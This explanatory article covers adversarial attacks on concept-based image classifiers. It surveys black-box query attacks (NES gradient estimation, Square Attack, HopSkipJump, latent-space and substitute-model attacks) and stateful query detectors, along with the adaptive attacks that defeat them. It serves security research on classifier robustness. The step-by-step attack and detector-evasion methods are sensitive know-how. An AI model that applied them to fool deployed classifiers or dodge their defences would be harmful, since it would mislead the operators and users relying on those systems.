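# Adversarial attacks on concept-based image classifiers using black-box queries and physical patches

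## What a concept-based classifier is, and how it can be attacked

An image classifier assigns a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes, such as bird species. Most current classifiers are neural networks that map pixels to a class in one long learned computation, and it is hard to tell by inspecting the network why it classified a given photograph as a hawk. A concept-based classifier splits the computation in two. The first part scores concepts, which are attributes that a person can name and check in the picture, such as "curved beak" or "striped wing". The second part predicts the class from those scores, and the concepts also serve as the explanation for the class.

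An attacker can make an image classifier predict the wrong class by altering the picture, often too slightly for a person to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and making one is an adversarial attack. A concept-based classifier outputs both concepts and a class, and an attacker may want to change one without changing the other.

### Concept predictor and class head

The usual design is the concept bottleneck model (CBM). *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) builds on an older idea and gives a simple way to turn an ordinary image network into a CBM. It resizes one layer to have exactly one neuron per concept and adds a training term that pulls each neuron towards its concept. The network up to and including that layer is the concept predictor, a function g from the image x to a list of concept scores. The rest is the class head, a function f from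 the scores to the class. The prediction is f(g(x)), so the image can affect the class only through the scores, which is why the model is called a "bottleneck".

The class head is often very small. For birds, Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the concept scores.

A toy classifier makes this concrete. It has three concepts, curved beak (c1), striped wing (c2) and red crown (c3), each with a score between 0 and 1, and a concept counts as present from 0.5. The class is "hawk" when

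2c1 + c2 − c3 − 1.5

is positive. A curved beak counts double and a red crown counts against. For one photograph the concept predictor gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, so the sum is 0.9 and the bird is a hawk with a curved beak, a striped wing and no red crown.

### Joint and sequential training

Training needs images that carry both a class label and a label for every concept. In joint training, the developer fits both parts at once by minimising

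total loss = class loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses)

over the training images. The class loss measures how far f(g(x)) is from the true class, each concept loss measures how far one score is from its true label, and λ is a positive number that sets the exchange rate. In sequential training, the developer first fits the concept predictor on the concept losses alone, and then fits the class head on the scores that it produces. Koh and colleagues point out that this amounts to letting λ grow without limit, while letting it shrink to zero gives back an ordinary classifier. They also tried an independent version, in which the class head learns from the true concept labels and meets predicted scores only in use.

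Joint training can change what a concept score means, because the class loss also influences the concept predictor. The score for "striped wing" can track striped wings less closely if that helps the model tell species apart. The scores then carry information beyond the concepts themselves, a problem sometimes called concept leakage. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, list it as the first major problem that researchers identified in CBMs. Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, found that jointly trained concepts were also easier for attackers to manipulate than sequentially trained ones.

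### The CUB birds

Most experiments on these attacks use the Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB) dataset. It has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with yes/no labels for 312 attributes. The TensorFlow version is split into 5,994 training images and 5,794 test images.

The labels are noisy because a single crowdworker supplied each one, and workers could disagree on, for example, whether a belly was red or rufous. To reduce this noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data are labelled as having black wings, all crows get that label. They then kept only the attributes that at least 10 species have after the vote, which left 112, and this processed version became the usual benchmark. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, call its concepts "expert-defined", but that can be true at most of the list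 of attributes, since crowdworkers supplied the labels.

After the vote, every bird of a species has the same concept labels, even when its tail is out of the frame. Opsahl and Antun (2024) object to this in *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*. In one of their controls, a simple linear classifier that received the true concept labels and no image classified the species correctly every time, so the labels are enough to identify the species. A network could therefore do well on the concepts by recognising the species first and deriving the attributes from it, with little use of the pixels that show the beak. This makes good concept accuracy on CUB weak evidence that the "curved beak" score depends on the beak.

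On the processed data, Koh and colleagues measured a species error of 19.9% for the joint model and 24.3% for the sequential one, against 17.5% for a standard network without concepts. The joint model used λ = 0.01 for each of the 112 concepts, so together the concept losses had about the same weight as the class loss. Both models got about 3% of concept labels wrong, or three or four per photograph. This is a real result, but less impressive than it sounds, because on average only about one label in ten is a "yes", and a predictor that always answers "absent" would be wrong about 10% of the time.

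Opsahl and Antun's models, trained on the same 112 concept labels, predicted concepts much less accurately. In all of their models, about half of the test images had 15 or more concept mistakes, which they consider about as good as guessing. They kept the image network frozen, whereas Koh and colleagues fine-tuned theirs, which may explain part of the gap. The gap matters a good deal for attacks, because changing a concept prediction that was already wrong proves little.

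Studies that test on CUB do not all use the same task. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) uses 15 of the species and all 312 attributes, while Zhang and colleagues used 15 concepts by default. Caltech, which hosts the dataset, warns that its images overlap with ImageNet, the large photo collection used to pretrain most of these networks, so accuracies on unattacked images may be inflated.

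### Concepts without concept labels

Few datasets have labels like CUB's. Post-hoc CBMs work around this by starting from an already trained network. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) describe two ways to find the concepts in that network.

One way to get concept scores is to use labels from a different dataset. For each concept, the developer collects pictures with and without it (Yuksekgonul and colleagues used 50 pairs), runs them through the network, and fits a flat boundary between the two groups in the network's internal representation. The direction perpendicular to that boundary represents the concept. A new image's score for the concept is the length of its representation along that direction, and a sparse linear class head predicts the class from the scores.

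The other way needs no concept pictures, because CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space, can turn the word "stripes" into a direction. *Explain via Any Concept* (Tan et al., 2024) describes a further step in some later models, where a language model proposes the concepts and CLIP then measures how well each one fits each image.

On CUB, the post-hoc model reached 58.8% accuracy, against 61.2% for the network it was built from. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 everyday classes, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0%. To recover the lost accuracy, Yuksekgonul and colleagues add a second path that runs from the internal representation straight to the class, which raises CIFAR-100 accuracy to 68.0%. Because this path bypasses the concept bottleneck, an attacker can in principle change the class without changing any concept score, which is impossible in a strict CBM.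 Post-hoc scores also have no natural threshold, such as 0.5, above which a concept counts as present, so anyone who claims to have "erased" a concept must first define one.

### Correcting a concept by hand

Besides its explanations, the main advantage of a CBM is that an expert can overrule it. Suppose the toy classifier gives a real hawk only 0.3 for "curved beak". The sum is then −0.3, and the classifier misses the hawk. A birder who looks at the photograph can set c1 to 1, and the class head then recomputes the sum as 1.1. Koh and colleagues call this an intervention.

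They tested it with simulated experts who always knew the true value. On knee x-rays, where the model uses ten clinical concepts to grade arthritis from 0 to 3, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The procedure is clumsier on CUB because the class head of the joint and sequential models takes raw scores that haven't yet been squashed to the range 0 to 1. A correction therefore sets the raw score to an extreme value seen in training (the 5th or 95th percentile). Accuracy also rose substantially on CUB, but only after several groups of related concepts were corrected.

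Interventions can also make predictions worse. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint x-ray model with λ = 0.01, which gave the concepts little weight in training, replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones made its predicted grades slightly less accurate. The class head had learned to use scores that no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

Like the expert, an attacker wants to set a concept score to a chosen value. But the attacker normally cannot access the concept layer and has to change the score by changing the image.

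### What the attacker wants

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. For a concept-based classifier, the goals need the most care because a person may check the concepts as well as the class. For this reason, *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) extends the definition of an adversarial example to settings where people assess the input, the class and the explanation.

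The toy classifier shows the possibilities:

| Attack | Curved beak (c1) | Striped wing (c2) | Red crown (c3) | Sum | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | hawk |
| Erase the striped wing | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | hawk |
| Introduce a red crown | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | hawk |
| Do both | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | hawk |
| Erase the curved beak | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.1 | not hawk |
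| Erase the beak, raise the wing | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.05 | hawk |
| Shift all three a little | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.36 | −0.06 | not hawk |

**Change the concepts, keep the class.** Sinha, Huai and colleagues study this goal, and they call its variants erasure, introduction and confounding (erasing some concepts while introducing others). Their example is a knee x-ray on which the model reports severe bone spurs while the arthritis grade stays the same. A doctor who trusts the concepts might prescribe drugs or even surgery for a problem that does not exist, and a check on the grade alone would reveal nothing. How hard the goal is depends on the weight of the concept. Striped wing is easy to erase. Curved beak carries double weight, so pushing it down to 0.4 flips the class unless the attacker raises striped wing to 0.95 at the same time. (There is a narrow band, from just above 0.45 to just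 below 0.5, where the beak counts as absent and the hawk survives without help.)

**Some attacks change the class but keep the concepts**, as Opsahl and Antun's does. In a strict CBM, the class depends only on the concept scores, so the scores must move, but each concept can keep the same yes/no reading at 0.5. The last row of the table is an example. With a linear class head, the shortest route to the class boundary moves every score in proportion to its weight. In the toy classifier, that route reaches the boundary after a distance of 0.37, at scores of 0.6, 0.65 and 0.35, without any concept crossing 0.5. Changing the class through the beak score alone takes a drop of 0.45. The smallest change in concept scores that loses the hawk therefore also leaves the explanation intact, which is awkward for defenders. Other weights would give other results, and how much the pixels must change depends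 on the concept predictor. An expert could still restore the hawk classification by setting "curved beak" to 1, but would have to correct a concept that already looks right.

An attack can change the predicted concepts and the class together so that they stay consistent. In Sridhar's example, changing "curved beak" to "straight beak" makes the classifier label a hawk as a crane. Because the explanation fits the wrong class, only someone who compares it with the photograph will notice the error. That person can correct it with one intervention on the beak concept.

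An experiment on one of these goals is weak evidence about the others. A model can keep predicting the same class even when its concept predictions change greatly. Zhang and colleagues argue that studies disagree about whether CBMs are robust partly because some measured the class and others the concepts.

### What the attacker can do and see

An attacker who controls the image file can change every pixel by a small amount. The perturbation budget then limits the change to any single pixel, as in the work of Sinha, Huai and colleagues. An attacker who controls only part of the scene can instead place a patch in it, a small visible region with a pattern optimised to mislead the model. The budget then limits the patch's area, and the pixels inside it can take any value that a printer can produce.

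An attacker has the most access in a white-box attack, with the model's weights available and the ability to compute its gradients, which measure how each output responds to a small change in each pixel. In a black-box query attack, the attacker can only submit images and read the answers. These answers are numerical scores in a score-based attack and only the final label in a decision-based attack.

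How much a black-box attacker can learn from a concept bottleneck model (CBM) depends on which outputs the service returns. It might return only the class, the class with a list of the concepts present, or every concept score. Suppose an attacker has lowered the "striped wing" score from 0.8 to 0.4, but the predicted class is still "hawk". An attacker who sees only the class can't tell that the score changed, while one who sees every score can follow the drop step by step.

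Most published attacks on concepts are white-box. For example, Opsahl and Antun's algorithm requires the gradients of the class loss and of individual concept scores. Sridhar computes the target change directly from the class head's weights and leaves black-box and physical attacks to future work.

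## Fooling a classifier through its answers alone

Attackers have long been able to fool ordinary image classifiers without access to the model's gradients. They can estimate a gradient from the returned scores, try random changes and keep those that help, or build the adversarial example on a different model and submit it to the target. The published experiments mostly try to change the predicted class.

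### Estimating a gradient from scores

Suppose a service returns a probability for every class. The attacker wants to raise a number L(x) computed from those probabilities, such as the probability of "crane" for a photograph x of a hawk. If the service returned concept scores, L could be one of those. A white-box attacker would compute the gradient of L, which gives one slope per pixel value, and shift every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises L.

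The obvious way to estimate the gradient without the weights takes two queries per pixel value, one with the value nudged up and one with it nudged down. Inception-v3, a common test network for ImageNet, takes images of 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 268,203 values in total. A single gradient therefore takes 536,406 queries, and the attack needs a new gradient after every step.

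Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, nudged all the pixel values at once instead. They borrowed the idea from natural evolution strategies (NES), a family of methods for optimising without gradients. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random direction u, with one number per pixel value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
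2. Query the model at x + su and at x − su, where s is a small step.
3. Compute (L(x + su) − L(x − su))u / (2s).
4. Repeat with new directions and average the results.

To see why the average approximates the gradient, write g for the true gradient and g·u for the sum of each slope times its nudge. For small s,

L(x + su) ≈ L(x) + s(g·u)

L(x − su) ≈ L(x) − s(g·u)

The difference is 2s(g·u), so step 3 gives about (g·u)u. Its first entry is (g₁u₁ + g₂u₂ + …)u₁. Over many draws, u₁² averages 1, while u₁u₂ and the other mixed products average 0 because the nudges are independent. The first entry therefore averages g₁, and the same holds for every other entry. Querying on both sides of x also cancels the effect of L's curvature, which adds the same amount to both answers.

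A two-pixel image is small enough to do by hand. Both pixels, p and q, are at 0.5, and the attacker doesn't know that L = 0.4p² + 0.2q. The true gradient at this point is (0.4, 0.2). With s = 0.1 and two directions, the attacker gets:

| u | L(x + su) | L(x − su) | Difference / (2s) | Times u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.264 | 0.144 | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.6) |
| (1, −1) | 0.224 | 0.184 | 0.2 | (0.2, −0.2) |

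The average is (0.4, 0.2), which is exactly right only because the two directions happened to be perpendicular and have the right length. If the second draw had been (0.5, 1), its result would have been (0.2, 0.4) and the average (0.4, 0.5), which is far too steep for the second pixel. But both signs would still have been correct, and Ilyas and colleagues use only those. Each step moves every pixel value up or down by a fixed amount, then clips the image to the perturbation budget.

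On real images they spent 50 queries per estimate, or 25 directions tried both ways, to learn about 268,203 slopes. Such an estimate is almost entirely noise. Its cosine with the true gradient, which would be 1 for a perfect match, is typically about √(25/268,203), or 0.01. It is still useful because its product with the true gradient is an average of terms (g·u)², and squares are never negative. So to a first approximation a small step along the estimate never lowers L, and the small gains add up over hundreds of steps. (Taking only the signs loses this guarantee, but the attack works in practice.)

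### The 2018 attack on ImageNet and Google Cloud Vision

Ilyas and colleagues set themselves a hard version of the task. Inception-v3 had to assign each image to one particular wrong class, chosen at random, and no pixel value could change by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 13 of 255 brightness levels). They tried three levels of access:

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
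|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top class only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The last row is based on 100 images and the others on 1,000. The paper calls the first setting "query-limited", although the experiment allowed up to one million queries. The median attack in that setting took 231 steps, at 50 queries per gradient. Earlier targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers had needed on the order of millions of queries.

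Queries also cost money. Clarifai, which sold a filter for indecent images, charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the median attack would have cost about $22 if the classifier returned all its probabilities and about $6,500 if it returned only labels.

In the second setting, the service reports only its top class, so the attacker learns nothing about "crane" while the answer is "hawk". The attacker therefore starts from a photograph of a crane and moves it towards the hawk picture in small stages. Between stages, the attack uses gradient estimates to raise the probability of "crane" so that it stays the top answer. The final picture looks like the hawk, but the model still returns "crane".

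When a classifier returns only labels, the attacker has no probability to raise, so Ilyas and colleagues used a substitute score. They added slight random noise to the picture 50 times and counted how often the classifier still returned the target class. Each score then takes 50 queries instead of one, so a gradient estimate takes 2,500. This explains nearly all of the increase in queries, since 2.7 million is about 54 times 49,624.

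They also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial labelling service. The service returned a varying number of labels per image, with "confidence scores" that were not probabilities, and Google had not published the full set of labels. Starting from a photograph of a dog, the attack produced a picture of skiers that the service labelled "dog" with a score of 91%. The skiing labels were gone, but "snow" and "winter" remained. Pixel values changed by up to 0.1, twice the limit in the ImageNet tests. The paper shows only this example and gives no query count, so it shows that the attack was possible but gives little evidence of how reliable it was or how many queries it needed.

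### Random search

Square Attack, which Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2020, doesn't estimate gradients at all. It changes a block of the picture, looks at the score, and keeps the change if it helped:

1. Add a starting pattern to the photograph, within the perturbation budget.
2. Pick a random square window. For each colour channel, set the whole window to the original values plus the full budget, or minus the full budget.
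3. Query the model once. If L has risen, keep the square, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with squares of different sizes until the class changes.

In the hawk example, L can be the probability of the most likely class other than "hawk". A failed square uses one query but doesn't set the attack back. A successful one changes a whole block of pixels as much as the perturbation budget allows, so a few may be enough to fool the classifier. SimBA, an older random search, instead picks one direction at a time from a fixed set of perpendicular directions and adds it to the image or subtracts it.

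Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, compared both with their own attack, RIBA. Any wrong class counted as a success, and each attack could use up to 10,000 queries. The limit per pixel value was 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and 0.05 on ImageNet. Each cell gives the success rate, then the mean and median number of queries:

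| Victim | SimBA | Square Attack | RIBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 99.8%, 233 / 116 | 100%, 147 / 67 | 100%, 107 / 50 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 84.8%, 1,567 / 1,021 | 99.6%, 221 / 31 | 99.2%, 239 / 66 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 80.4%, 1,154 / 690 | 99.9%, 204 / 102 | 100%, 311 / 79 |

RIBA needs fewer queries because it does most of its trial and error without querying the classifier. During the attack, it trains a network with a single hidden layer of six units to predict how well a new perturbation would do, given the ones tried so far. Between queries, it uses those predictions to adjust its perturbations 120 times. On ImageNet, it also searches for a coarse 32 × 32 pattern and enlarges it, which reduces the search to 3,072 numbers.

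RIBA's median query count on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, is 22.5% lower than Square Attack's, as the paper's abstract reports. But its mean is about 50% higher, and an attacker with one picture to disguise can't know in advance whether it will be an easy one. The pattern reverses on Inception-v3, where Square Attack needs fewer queries on most images, partly because its designers tuned the starting pattern for convolutional networks, the older type of architecture. On the hardest 5% of images, however, it needs 2,779 queries on average, compared with 2,069 for RIBA.

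Krone and colleagues also tried RIBA on a CIFAR-10 model trained on adversarial examples. RIBA fooled the model on 18 of 100 images, the same number as a standard white-box attack with 10,000 gradient steps, so access to the gradients would probably have helped little.

### Working from labels alone

When the service returns only a class, most small changes to the picture teach the attacker nothing. The exception is at the decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the class changes. HopSkipJump, a 2020 attack by Jianbo Chen, Michael Jordan and Martin Wainwright, therefore does most of its work there. For the hawk it runs like this:

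1. **Find the boundary.** Start from a picture that the model does not classify as a hawk, such as random noise. Query the point halfway between it and the hawk photograph, keep the half whose two ends have different classes, and repeat. Ten queries narrow the gap to about a thousandth of the original distance.
2. **Estimate its direction.** From the boundary point, try many small random steps u. Score a step +1 if the model no longer answers "hawk" and −1 if it does, and average the scores times u. The result points roughly straight out of the hawk region.
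3. **Step** in that direction, away from the hawk region.
4. **Return to the boundary** by halving the line back to the hawk photograph. If the estimate was good, the new boundary point is closer to the photograph than the last one. Go back to step 2.

The attack has a wrong class from the start, and the queries go into making the change smaller.

The two-pixel example shows why an attacker needs more queries when the classifier returns only labels. Suppose the class changes when L exceeds 0.2, so that the point (0.5, 0.5) lies on the boundary. The same four queries as before now return only +1, −1, +1 and −1. These labels show that L rises along both directions, but not that the slopes are 0.6 and 0.2. The estimated direction is therefore (1, 0) instead of (0.4, 0.2), which misses the effect of the second pixel completely. The average over enough random directions does settle on the right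 direction, but a label with two possible values carries at most one bit, much less than a score. Label-only attacks also need queries to find the boundary again in every round.

Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, ran HopSkipJump against newer rivals on 200 ImageNet photographs per model. They measured the overall size of the change, the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. For scale, changing every value of a 224 × 224 image by 0.05 gives a size of 19.4. These are their averages when any wrong class would do:

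| Attack | ResNet-50, 1,000 queries | ResNet-50, 10,000 queries | ViT, 1,000 queries | ViT, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 29.0 | 4.7 | 28.6 | 4.6 |
| CGBA | 23.0 | 9.5 | 13.2 | 1.7 |
| LGC (their own) | 7.3 | 2.4 | 11.0 | 3.1 |

On ResNet-50, HopSkipJump needs between 1,000 and 2,500 queries to bring the overall size of its change to the image below 19.4. Square Attack typically needs fewer than about 100 queries with access to the model's scores, although it limits the change to each pixel rather than the overall size. When the attack must produce one particular wrong class, HopSkipJump's average change is still 21.6 after 10,000 queries.

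### Searching a generative model's latent space

CGBA searches the pixels directly, along a curved path near the boundary. LGC does the same search in the latent space of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and decodes the code back into an image. The code has far fewer numbers to search over than the image, and changes to it tend to alter shapes and textures rather than add speckle.

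Decoding also blurs the picture, which would make the attack noticeable. LGC avoids most of the blur by decoding both the changed and original codes and adding only the difference to the photograph.

This is a clear improvement on ResNet-50, but on the ViT, CGBA's change is smaller after 10,000 queries. Khine and colleagues also claim a sixfold reduction for targeted attacks on ResNet-50, from CGBA's 77.9 to 12.8, but CGBA did worst of all the attacks in that test. The reduction from HopSkipJump's 21.6 is less than twofold.

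*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model, which generates an image by cleaning up noise in a series of steps. The method takes the photograph five steps back towards noise and then cleans it up again. Before the first cleaning step and after each one, a score-based attack adjusts the latent code using at most 60 or 120 queries, for a total of at most 360 or 720 per image.

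They tested six such attacks on eleven ImageNet classifiers, which averaged 89.4% accuracy on the untouched photographs. The most effective was a variant of the NES estimate that needs fewer queries because it compares every L(x + su) with the same L(x). It cut average accuracy to 21.3% with 360 queries and 12.1% with 720. Square Attack in the latent space was much less effective than NES, leaving accuracy at 37.7% and 24.1%. A method's rank in pixel space is therefore a poor guide to its performance in latent space. Steering the generator towards the classifier's second-ranked class lowered accuracy further, to 6.1%, but the pictures looked less natural.

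These attacks don't limit how much a pixel may change. Chen and colleagues instead report FID, a statistic that measures how closely a set of images resembles a set of real photographs, with lower values indicating a closer match. The 720-query attack scored 59.6, against 57.8 for the untouched photographs. But FID describes the whole set, not whether a particular hawk still looks like the same hawk. This matters for concepts because if the generator really straightens a beak, a model that reports a straight beak is correct.

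The same freedom may explain why accuracy fell from 83.2% to 9.6% on four ImageNet models trained on adversarial examples. Such training usually prepares a model for small pixel changes, but the generator can make other kinds of changes.

A latent version of HopSkipJump reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 37.9% after 360 queries, but only to 45.2% after 7,200. Extra queries bring the image closer to the original but keep it right at the decision boundary, where the rounding from saving it as an 8-bit file is often enough to restore the correct class. An attacker who sees only labels therefore has to leave some margin, which requires a larger change to the image.

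### Substitute models

An attacker can also avoid most queries by running a white-box attack on a substitute model of their own and submitting only the result to the target. This can work because adversarial examples often transfer, which means a picture made to fool one network also fools another.

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than a hundred ways to improve transfer and tests them under the same conditions. With ResNet-50 as the substitute and a limit of 16/255 per pixel value, a basic iterative attack fooled ResNet-50 itself on 99.6% of images, but it fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, on 36.5% and a ViT on 7.5%. GRA, a later refinement, raised those last two rates to 84.6% and 46.3%. Making a classifier output a chosen class is harder. Ilyas and colleagues cite an earlier attack on Clarifai in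 which only 18% of the targeted examples transferred.

Transfer works better if the substitute imitates the victim, and the attacker can train it on the victim's answers. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) use this idea in *Contract And Conquer* to build an attack that they claim provably succeeds. The attacker first queries the victim on 300 pictures, made up of the photograph under attack and the most similar ones from a large pool, and trains a small network to copy the answers. A white-box attack on the copy produces a candidate, which the attacker submits to the victim. If the victim still gives the right class, the attacker adds the candidate and that answer to the training set, retrains the copy, and searches a smaller region around the failed candidate.

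The theorem says that the attack succeeds by round k at the latest, where k is the first round for which

tᵏ ≤ m / (δG)

Here t is the factor by which the region shrinks, δ is its initial radius, G is an upper bound on the copy's gradient, and m is the margin by which the copy must reproduce each of the victim's answers. After a failure, the copy has learned to answer "hawk" at the failed candidate with margin m. Once the region is small enough, the copy's scores can't change by m inside it, so the copy has no adversarial example there. This contradicts the proof's assumption that the white-box attack on the copy finds one in every round, so the victim must have given a wrong answer before the region became that small.

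The guarantee therefore depends heavily on the assumption about the copy, which fails if the victim has no adversarial example within δ of the photograph, since no attack can then succeed. Chistyakova and Pautov say that their assumptions can be checked in practice, and they list weakening this one as future work. The bound on the number of rounds can also be large. It is 252 with their t = 0.99 and δ = 0.125 and with moderate values invented here for illustration, m = 0.1 and G = 10. Their ImageNet tests allowed about 500 queries, and the first training set uses 300 of them.

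In those tests the attack had access only to labels and fooled ResNet-50 on all 100 photographs, with 488 queries on average. HopSkipJump also succeeded on every photograph, but it made larger changes. The largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.361 for HopSkipJump and 0.153 for the new attack. This is a real improvement at such a low query count, but 0.153 is still about three times the usual ImageNet limit of 0.05. It also exceeds the stated search radius of 0.125, which appears to conflict with the description of the method.

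### Which attack leads in 2026

No attack is best in all of these tests. Among attacks that use the classifier's scores and limit the change to each pixel, Square Attack and RIBA perform similarly, and their order depends on the victim model and on whether the mean or the median is compared. With labels only, LGC does best on ResNet-50, while CGBA does best on the ViT if the attacker can make 10,000 queries. The diffusion attack does well with at most 720 queries, but under a looser limit on changes to the picture.

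Published results for Square Attack on a ViT-B show why attacks can't be ranked by query count alone. Krone and colleagues report 99.9% success with changes of up to 0.05 per pixel value. Chistyakova and Pautov report 26% with changes of up to 0.25, which should have made the attack easier. Their 500-query limit can't explain the gap, because half of Krone and colleagues' successful attacks took 102 queries or fewer. The two networks probably had different weights, as their accuracies on clean images were 81.1% and 85.2%. The implementations or settings may have differed too.

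The attacker's goal matters at least as much. On Inception-v3, with the same limit of 0.05, a 2018 attack needed a median of 11,550 queries, and Square Attack needed 31 in the 2026 comparison. The 2018 attack had to produce one particular class out of a thousand, while Square Attack could stop at any wrong answer. The search methods also differ, and the two medians alone don't show how much each difference contributes to the gap.

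Papers also count queries and successes differently. Krone and colleagues average queries over successful attacks only, which makes a method that fails on the hard images look more efficient. SimBA's mean of 1,567 queries on Inception-v3, for example, leaves out the 15% of images on which it failed. Chistyakova and Pautov list exactly 500 queries for Square Attack on ImageNet, which suggests that they counted the full query budget even when the class changed early. Wang and colleagues count every misclassified picture as a success, including any that the classifier would have got wrong without an attack.

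Comparisons within one paper are safer, though they usually favor the new method. For example, Krone and colleagues tuned RIBA on one of the models in their comparison and ran the competing methods with recommended settings. All of these counts also depend on the service returning accurate answers and its operator doing nothing about a long run of nearly identical pictures.

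## Defences against attacks by query

The operator of an online classifier sees every query and controls every answer. The operator can look for the long runs of similar pictures that an attack needs, add noise so that small differences between answers become unreliable, or return misleading scores without changing the predicted class. These defences can make standard attacks less successful or increase the resources they need, but several published defences did much worse once attackers adapted to them.

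### Remembering past queries

An attacker who estimates a gradient at a hawk photograph submits dozens of copies that differ only by faint noise, while a birdwatcher's uploads mostly show different birds. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector on this difference. It is "stateful" because it keeps a record of earlier queries. For each account, it works like this:

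1. Pass the new picture through a similarity encoder, a network that turns it into a code of 256 numbers.
2. Find the 50 closest codes in the account's record and average their distances from the new one.
3. If the average is below a threshold, treat the query as part of an attack, close the account and clear the record. Otherwise, add the code to the record.

The encoder has to recognise a disguised copy. Shifting a photograph slightly changes most of its pixel values, so comparing pixels would miss it. Chen, Carlini and Wagner therefore trained the encoder to minimise

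‖a − a′‖² + max(0, 10 − ‖b − c‖²)

where a and a′ are the codes of a picture and an altered version of it (rotated or brightened, say), and b and c are the codes of two different pictures. The first term pulls copies together, and the second pushes different pictures apart until their squared distance reaches 10.

The threshold determines how often the detector flags honest users. In this case, 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures would trigger it if they arrived in random order. At that rate, a customer who submits a thousand unrelated pictures would lose an account about once on average, and the paper concedes that a real service may need a lower rate. Real uploads are also less varied than random draws, so someone who submits sixty video frames of the same hawk would look much like an attacker.

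The detector caught both of the label-only attacks that Chen, Carlini and Wagner ran against it. The boundary attack, a predecessor of HopSkipJump, needed 14,720 queries per adversarial example and triggered 288 detections. The label-only version of NES needed 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377 detections. Each attack was detected about once every 51 queries, which is as early as possible because the test needs 50 earlier pictures. Both attacks still succeeded every time, but an attacker would need to open hundreds or thousands of accounts.

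They then tried to evade their own detector with query blinding, which means altering each picture before submitting it so that it looks new to the detector but keeps its class. The best version, which used a network trained to make these alterations, succeeded on 76% of pictures with 97 detections each, or about 138 queries per account. An attacker with a single account could instead hide the suspicious queries among unrelated ones. If the service stores the last 10,000 queries, they estimate that this raises the cost of one adversarial example from about $20 to about $1,500.

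Attacks through a substitute model leave no such trail because the attacker does most of the work offline. Chen, Carlini and Wagner suggest adding a form of adversarial training against these attacks. In their test, the training raised the error rate on unattacked pictures from 7.8% to 14.6%, which affects honest users much more than the detector's false alarms do.

### Attackers who learn from rejections

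Closing accounts deters attackers only if they need many accounts. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) found in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* that newer attacks need very few. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack needed an average of two accounts to get past the 2019 detector, and SurFree, a label-only attack that searches random directions, needed an average of three.

Blacklight, a 2022 detector by Huiying Li and colleagues, keeps one record for all users, so it doesn't depend on accounts. It rejects suspicious queries instead of banning anyone. For each picture, it rounds the pixel values, computes short fingerprints of many stretches of pixels, and keeps 50 of them. Rounding removes most faint noise, so near-copies share many fingerprints. At the default setting, Blacklight rejects a new picture that shares about half of its fingerprints with any earlier one.

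But a rejection is also an answer. It tells the attacker that two pictures were too similar, while a normal reply shows that they were different enough. Feng and colleagues modified six existing attacks to use this feedback and space their queries just far enough apart to pass. The modified attacks use no knowledge of which detector is running. These are the success rates against Blacklight on 100 ImageNet photographs, with up to 100,000 queries each:

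| Attack | Answers used | Before | After | Mean queries when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, chosen class | scores | 0% | 100% | 10,551 |
| Square Attack | scores | 0% | 84% | 173 |
| SurFree | labels | 0% | 93% | 1,006 |
| HopSkipJump, chosen class | labels | 0% | 50% | 27,620 |
| QEBA, chosen class | labels | 0% | 50% | 37,924 |
| Boundary attack | labels | 0% | 38% | 4,262 |

QEBA is a variant of HopSkipJump that searches fewer dimensions. The abstract's claim that success rises to "almost 100%" is true of the best attack on each dataset, but not of all six attacks. The 0% success rates are also a weak baseline, because the unmodified attacks stopped at the first rejection. Just drawing another random candidate after a rejection raised SurFree's success rate from 0% to 71%, and adjusting the spacing added the remaining 22 points. For NES, retrying alone had no effect, and the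 whole gain came from the adjustment.

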